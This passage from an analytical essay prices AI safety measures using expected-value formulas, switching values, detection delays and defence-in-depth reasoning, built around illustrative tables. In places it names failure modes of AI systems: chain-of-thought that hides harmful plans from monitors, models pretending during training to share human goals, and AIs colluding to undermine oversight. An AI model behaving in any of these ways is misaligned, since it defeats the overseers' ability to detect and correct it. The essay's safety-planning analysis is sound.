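value = sum over all scenarios of [probability × (direct effect − extra risk taken − protection crowded out)] − cost

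For each scenario, the planner works out the expression in round brackets and multiplies it by the scenario's probability. The planner then adds up the results and subtracts the cost, does the same for every other option the budget could buy, and compares the measure with the best of them.

That comparison already accounts for opportunity cost, so the formula has no separate term for it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, defines value for money similarly, as the extent to which a proposal "optimises social value within a constrained budget". A proposal can do a lot of good and still fail that standard if the same budget could have done more.

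The cost is the price of the measure, converted into points of risk at a fixed rate. It should not include the value of whatever else the money could have bought, because the comparison with the best alternative already covers that.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. They add probabilities of 60% for scenario A, 30% for B and 10% for C to the earlier example, in which four options ranked differently under different robustness measures.

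People take extra risk equal to 30% of the protection they believe they have, which is close to the rate in Gan's model of racing laboratories. They believe each measure has its full effect, which is 10 points for Narrow, 4 for Modest and 9 for Strong. Nobody notices when a measure fails, so they take the same extra risk in every scenario.

Narrow also leads legislators to drop a law on the security of AI models that companies use internally, because the law now seems unnecessary. It would have removed 2 points of risk in B and C and none in A.

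| Option | Direct effect in A, B, C | Average direct effect | Extra risk taken | Average protection crowded out | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow | 10, 0, 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Modest | 4, 4, 3 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Strong | 9, 9, −6 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0 | 4.8 |

On direct effects alone, Narrow averages 6.0 and Modest 3.9, even with Narrow's zeros in B and C included. People's reactions lower Narrow's score by 3.8 points and Modest's by only 1.2, which puts Modest ahead, 2.7 to 2.2. A planner who allowed for collapse but ignored these reactions would therefore choose Narrow, the worse option.

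The net result in each scenario shows where the loss arises.

| Option | Net result in A | Net result in B | Net result in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 7 | −5 | −5 |
| Modest | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Strong | 6.3 | 6.3 | −8.7 |

Narrow passes the sign test on its direct effects, but it leaves people 5 points worse off whenever it collapses.

The three measures cost the same, so their cost matters only when comparing them with Nothing. If that cost is equivalent to 2.5 points, Narrow's value drops to −0.3, Modest's to 0.2 and Strong's to 2.3. The planner would then do better to keep the money than to spend it on Narrow.

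Counting opportunity cost twice can change the decision. Suppose a planner must choose between Strong, worth 4.8 points, and Modest, worth 2.7. Strong is better by 2.1 points. But if the planner deducts the forgone 2.7 points from Strong's value and then compares the remaining 2.1 with Modest's 2.7, Modest seems better, because the planner has counted the loss of Modest against Strong twice.

### How far off can the numbers be?

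A *switching value* is the value of an input at which the decision changes. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has chapters on switching values and sensitivity analysis, which examines how results change with the inputs. In the example, several switching values are easy to work out.

- **The probability of A.** Narrow gains 7 points in A and loses 5 otherwise, so it does net harm if A is less than about 42% likely. With C held at 10%, Narrow becomes the best of the four options only if A is more than about 82% likely.
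- **The probability of C.** Strong beats Modest by 3.5 points in A and B, and loses to it by 10.5 in C. Keeping A twice as likely as B, Strong falls behind if C is more than 25% likely.
- **The weight on harm.** If the planner counts each point of net harm more than about 3.4 times as heavily as a point of benefit, Modest overtakes Strong at the original probabilities.
- **The extra risk people take.** If people use up less than about 22% of the protection they believe they have, instead of 30%, Narrow moves ahead of Modest. Strong stays ahead of Modest until the figure reaches 72%.

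As harm is given more weight, Narrow stops being worthwhile before Strong does. Narrow is worse than doing nothing once harm counts more than 2.1 times as much as benefit. At a weight of 3, Strong is worth about 3.1 points, Modest 2.7 and Narrow −1.8. A planner who counts the reactions as harm should therefore reject Narrow first, even though a cautious planner might have preferred it to Strong because it never adds risk directly. Someone who feels responsible only for direct effects could reasonably disagree, since other people decide to take the extra risk.

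The last switching value is the most awkward because the choice between Narrow and Modest depends on how much of their protection people use up, which nobody has measured for AI. Studies of seat belts and bicycle helmets suggested that people use up little of it, but studies of levees suggested that they can use up a lot. The choice between Strong and Modest doesn't depend much on this number, so a planner choosing between them should focus on the probability of C instead. Knowing in advance whether C will happen would be worth up to 1.05 points on average, because the planner could then choose Modest in C and Strong otherwise.

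### What slow detection costs

Each scenario so far has held from the start. A measure may also work well for a year or two and then collapse, in which case its value depends on how long people keep relying on it before somebody notices.

Engineers face the same problem when standby safety equipment, such as a backup pump, fails undetected. In *Availability of Systems*, a lecture at the Politecnico di Milano, Zio (2024) derives the share of time such equipment is out of action. The same derivation works for an assumption behind an AI safety measure.

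Suppose the assumption fails at a constant rate f per year, somebody checks it every T years, and repair is immediate. The chance that it has failed by time t after a check is 1 − e^(−ft). Averaging this from one check to the next gives

share of time unprotected = 1 − (1 − e^(−fT))/(fT)

When fT is small, this is about fT/2, because the chance of a failure between two checks is about fT and a failure lasts for half the interval on average.

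With f = 0.5, the assumption lasts two years on average. The last column of the table shows how the delay affects Narrow's value if the world starts in scenario A. Narrow is worth 7 points while it works and −5 after it collapses, so if u is the share of time unprotected, its average value is 7 − 12u.

| Time between checks | Share of time unprotected | Approximation fT/2 | Value of Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
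| 3 months | 6% | 6% | 6.3 |
| 6 months | 11.5% | 12.5% | 5.6 |
| 1 year | 21% | 25% | 4.4 |
| 2 years | 37% | 50% | 2.6 |
| 5 years | 63% | Not usable | −0.6 |

Modest is worth 2.8 points in both A and B, so it overtakes Narrow when the checks are two years apart. When they are five years apart, Narrow is worse than having no safety measure, although it worked perfectly on the first day.

These figures are optimistic because they assume perfect checks. Zio adds terms for the time equipment is out of service for maintenance, for mistakes during a check that leave it disabled, and for equipment that fails when needed. With AI, the more likely mistake is that a reviewer judges a failed assumption to be sound. If each review has an even chance of catching the failure, the average time to catch it triples, from about half a review interval to one and a half. That calculation assumes the reviews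 are independent, but reviewers who only repeat the release tests will miss the move to internal use every time.

Assuming immediate repair is also optimistic, since a legislature may need a year to amend a law. If checks happen every six months and repairs take a year, the measure is not working about 39% of the time, which is slightly worse than with checks every two years and immediate repairs. A regulator may therefore do more good by speeding up repairs than by checking more often.

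### How often to check

Checks use up time and money, so more of them are not always better. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, worked out the best interval for equipment that can't do its job during a test. If a test takes a time s, the share of time without protection is about

fT/2 + s/T

Testing less often increases the first part and reduces the second. The total is smallest when T = √(2s/f). For a component that fails once in 10,000 hours on average and takes 10 hours to test, the best interval is 447 hours.

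The exact test interval matters little. In that example, any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps the unprotected time within 10% of the minimum. Lofgren and colleagues also considered a component whose failure rate they knew only to within a factor of about three either way. The best interval then ranged from about five weeks to four months, which was still precise enough to rule out testing once a year.

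To apply this to an AI measure, let s be the protection lost because staff are busy with the review. If s equals the protection the measure provides in a month, and f is 0.5, the best interval between reviews is about seven months. By the same approximation, reviewing once a year would lose only about 15% more protection than reviewing at the best interval. A planner who can't tell whether an assumption will last one year or three can therefore still set a sensible schedule.

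### Stated assumptions, expiry dates and review triggers

The easiest improvement is to write down, when adopting a measure, what must be true for it to work and what evidence would show that this is no longer true, because people can't check an unstated assumption. Without that record, T is in effect the time until a disaster or a lucky disclosure reveals the failure.

A *review trigger* is an event that starts a check ahead of schedule, so a failure that sets it off doesn't have to wait for the next routine review. The following triggers are suggestions for measures that have collapsed or could collapse.

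| Measure | Assumption to state | Event that should start a review |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Dangerous models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train | A developer trains one of the world's most capable models with less |
| Testing before release | Most of the risk comes from released models | A company uses a model internally for more than three months before releasing it |
| Monitoring written reasoning | The reasoning reveals dangerous plans | Investigators find a harmful act that the reasoning concealed |

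A trigger works only if somebody has to report the event. Kaplan's disclosure about Claude's training would have set off the trigger for the computing threshold, but it was voluntary.

Event-based reviews already exist in Europe. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to carry out a risk management process for every major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model that poses systemic risk or significantly updating an existing one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer and based largely on the EU code, has sections on updating the report about a model and on monitoring the model after release. Major deployment decisions are good times to re-examine a model, but a trigger tied only to release has the same weakness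 as a release test, because it doesn't apply to a company that never releases a model.

An *expiry date* ends a measure unless somebody renews it. It prompts a review and can speed up repairs, because legislators have to act by a set date. But if legislators are deadlocked, a useful measure may lapse along with the useless ones.

The example shows roughly when that loss is worth accepting. Suppose nobody will ever review Narrow, so the only choice is when to let it lapse. Ending it loses 7 points if it still works and saves 5 if it has collapsed, so it should end once the chance of collapse passes 7/12, or about 58%. With f = 0.5, the chance reaches that level after 21 months. An earlier expiry date would do more harm than good unless it prompted a proper review.

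The constant rate f suits assumptions that may fail at any moment, such as the honesty of a model's written reasoning. Other assumptions become outdated on a fairly predictable schedule. At the central estimate of efficiency gains, a tenfold margin in a computing threshold lasts about 15 months, so legislators could include a date for revising the threshold in the original law.

Measures that are easy to abandon deserve some extra credit in the comparison, as long as somebody is checking whether it is time to abandon them. Suppose the planner notices any collapse at once and can switch from Narrow to Modest without loss, which also ends the extra risk and the crowding out. Narrow then earns 7 points in A and the same as Modest in the other scenarios, 2.8 or 1.8. Its average is 5.2 points, more than Strong's 4.8. Strong would be worth 5.85 with the same freedom to switch, but if Strong is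 something like a merger of the leading AI projects, nobody may be able to undo it.

### How one funder's model handles "no effect"

Rethink Priorities, which advises donors, has made a rare attempt to put numbers on both failures. Its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, released in 2023, compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. A user enters a range for each uncertain quantity, and the model draws 150,000 random combinations of values by default. For each combination, it also randomly selects whether the project works, achieves nothing or backfires.

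In the model's often-quoted settings for one AI project, the project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that the effect is good and a 30% chance that it is bad. The project therefore has a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm.

These settings describe a hypothetical "AI misalignment megaproject" that costs at least $8 billion. They are not estimates for AI safety work in general, or for any existing law or test. The megaproject also had a higher chance of failing than a small project under these settings, which puzzled a reader. A developer of the model agreed with the reader's reasoning, expected to revise some of the templates, and said users should take all the default assumptions lightly.

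Even so, the settings show how much more "no effect" can matter than harm. In the quoted version, a bad result is 30% as large as a good one. If a success removes s points of risk, the average benefit is

0.0189s − 0.0081 × 0.3s ≈ 0.0165s

Removing every chance of harm would raise the expected value by about 15%, while doubling the chance of having an effect, from 2.7% to 5.4%, would raise it by 100%. If these numbers are right, a donor who worries mainly about backfiring is focusing on the smaller problem.

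"No effect" is broader than collapse. The 97.3% includes both projects whose assumptions failed and projects that could never have worked. In one user's run of the template, the share of simulations with no effect was even higher, above 99.6%, because Rethink Priorities also records no benefit when no catastrophe would have occurred anyway or when one occurs despite the project. A smoke alarm in a house that never catches fire makes no difference to the outcome, but it hasn't stopped working. Collapse concerns the change in *risk*, so the pricing formula uses direct effects rather than outcomes.

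The distinction matters to cautious donors. In a related report, Rethink Priorities (2023) modelled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects, all beneficial on average, and gave extra weight to disappointing results in two ways. When it penalised spending that made no difference to what happened, or made things worse, slight caution turned every project with a 45% chance of harm (if it had any effect) into a net loss. When it instead penalised failures to lower the *risk*, those projects stayed positive if they had a 90% chance of having an effect, but turned negative at the higher level of caution if they had a 20% chance.

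That second result suggests that the chance of having no effect can decide whether a cautious donor should fund a project. But the report can't separate this from the risk of harm, because every project with a 20% chance of an effect also had a 45% chance of harm, and the harm could be larger than in the other projects. A version with a low chance of any effect and very little chance of harm would show how much collapse alone affects the decision.

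Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a newer model that the organisation uses to divide donations among charitable funds. Some of its settings penalise both a chance of no impact and a chance of harm. Users can also enter a multiplier for how advances in AI will change what a fund achieves, with a figure below 1 if those advances undermine the fund's plan. This comes close to accounting for collapse, but a multiplier of 0.5 could mean either that the plan will certainly become half as useful or that it has an even chance of becoming useless. The two cases call for different checks and backups.

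Rethink Priorities acknowledges a similar gap in how the model treats larger budgets. As a fund grows, each extra dollar achieves less, but the model doesn't distinguish a falling chance of success from a rising chance of backfiring or of having no effect.

Neither model includes the reactions that decided between Narrow and Modest, such as a company taking more risk because it trusts a test. The 2023 report covers only first-order effects. The newer methodology discusses one funder crowding out another, but says this is hard to model because there is little data on what the other funder would have done. It also warns that one bad action in AI policy could damage related efforts. A planner who uses these models for AI safety measures would have to add terms for the missing reactions.

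### Are the probabilities just invented?

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows the probability of scenario A, so a value of 2.2 points is false precision. Rethink Priorities, which makes such models, partly agrees. It warns that entering a range for an unknown quantity can give "a false sense of confidence", because the range may be somewhat arbitrary. The model also samples each quantity independently, although some are probably correlated, and it can't account for factors its designers left out.

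The usual reply is that people who refuse to write down probabilities still use them. For example, a team that funds Narrow over Modest is acting as if A is quite likely. When Rethink Priorities launched the newer model in May 2026, it argued that a donor without a model has to keep many assumptions in mind and apply them consistently, which is impossible in practice. Writing the assumptions down at least lets other people see which one they disagree with.

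This reply justifies writing numbers down, but not trusting the answer to one decimal place. Switching values make the formula more useful because they require less knowledge. Two planners who put C at 5% and 20% can both support Strong over Modest, because both estimates are below the switching value of 25%. If their estimates are 15% and 40%, their disagreement about C affects which option they should choose, and the formula can't settle it. They could look for more evidence about C, or use a rule that needs no probabilities, such as minimax regret.

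*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* says that directly estimating how much risk a project removes is probably too complicated. It suggests looking at the steps by which the project is supposed to work and estimating the chance of success. That fits the formula well, because the steps are also the assumptions a planner should state and check. For example, it is easier to find evidence about whether staff act on a monitor's alerts than about "scenario A".

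### What about dangers nobody has thought of?

The formula adds up only the scenarios on the planner's list, but DiGiovanni's account of robustness depends on undiscovered ways of backfiring. To address this, the planner can add a scenario called "something else" and work out how bad it would have to be to change the decision.

If "something else" has a probability of 5% and the probabilities of the other scenarios shrink in proportion, Strong's lead over Modest in the known scenarios is 0.95 × 2.1, or about 2 points. To cancel that lead, Strong would have to be 40 points worse than Modest in the unknown scenario. If the unknown scenario has a probability of 20%, a gap of 8.4 points is enough. That is smaller than the 10.5-point gap in scenario C, so a planner who expects many surprises has good reason to be wary of Strong.

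Unknown ways to collapse matter much less to this choice. If both measures turned out to be useless in the unknown scenario, the extra risk would be 2.7 points with Strong and 1.2 with Modest. Strong would still be ahead even if that scenario had a 20% probability. The loss from a collapse is limited to the protection itself and the reactions to it, but nobody can say in advance how much damage an undiscovered reversal might do.

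This is a valid argument for giving harm extra weight, but it doesn't justify ignoring collapse, because the cautious choice here is Modest, and the same caution makes Narrow look worse. The calculation also can't help a planner who has no idea whether the gap in the unknown scenario is 4 points or 400. Rethink Priorities ran into a similar problem when it found that rare, extreme values accounted for a large part of the average even for fairly ordinary projects. It noted that the average could become "massively negative" if the projects most likely to backfire also did so in the futures with the most at stake.

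### When one measure covers for another

The formula evaluates one measure at a time, but companies and governments use many. If a monitor stops working, containment may still work. One could therefore argue that the collapse of one measure is not a great loss, and that planners should evaluate all their measures together.

Engineers call this approach *defence in depth*, and how well it works depends on whether the layers fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten safety techniques, each of which has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

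Even slight dependence between the techniques' failures removes most of the benefit of combining them. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten techniques at once, the chance of total failure is at least 1%, however many layers the planner adds. That 1% is 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques and judged which of seven conditions might make each one fail. One condition is that models learn early in training to pretend to share people's goals. Another is that AI abilities advance very far or in sudden jumps.

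Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies train models today: training a model on human ratings of its answers, on ratings by another AI, or on the answers of a weaker supervisor. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and the two that use AI ratings or a weaker supervisor are also vulnerable to AI systems colluding with one another. A company that combined all three would have safeguards that share most of their weaknesses.

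Other pairs of techniques share far fewer failure conditions. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In *representation engineering*, researchers find and change the internal patterns a model uses to represent concepts such as honesty. The analysis lists only one condition that defeats both: the model carries the wrong lesson from its safety training into new situations. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

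The analysis is theoretical and, by its own description, exploratory and highly uncertain. A mark in its table shows that a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely that is. The table and the text are also inconsistent in places. For one technique, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, the table shows no weakness to deception, but according to the text, deception could be a problem. The analysis is a good guide to which questions to ask about a collection of measures, but it can't provide the probabilities for the formula.

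A planner can still apply the formula to a collection of measures by treating the collection as one option. Suppose the budget doubles, so the planner can afford two of the three measures. Suppose also that the risk starts at 10 points in every scenario, that direct effects add up until no risk is left, and that people believe any pair removes all 10 points. They then take 3 points of extra risk.

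| Pair | Net result in A | Net result in B | Net result in C | Value before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and Modest | 7 | −1 | −2 | 3.7 |
| Narrow and Strong | 7 | 4 | −11 | 4.3 |
| Modest and Strong | 7 | 7 | −6 | 5.7 |

Modest does serve as a backup for Narrow in scenario B, where it removes 4 points of risk after Narrow collapses. But people have taken 3 points of extra risk and lost a law worth 2, so they are still 1 point worse off than with no measures. A backup can replace the protection a collapsed measure was supposed to give and still not undo what people did because they trusted that measure.

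The pairs also show that a measure's value depends on what is already in place. Narrow is worth 2.2 points alone but adds only 1.0 to Modest. Adding it to Strong lowers the total from 4.8 to 4.3, so a planner who already has Strong should reject Narrow even if it is free.
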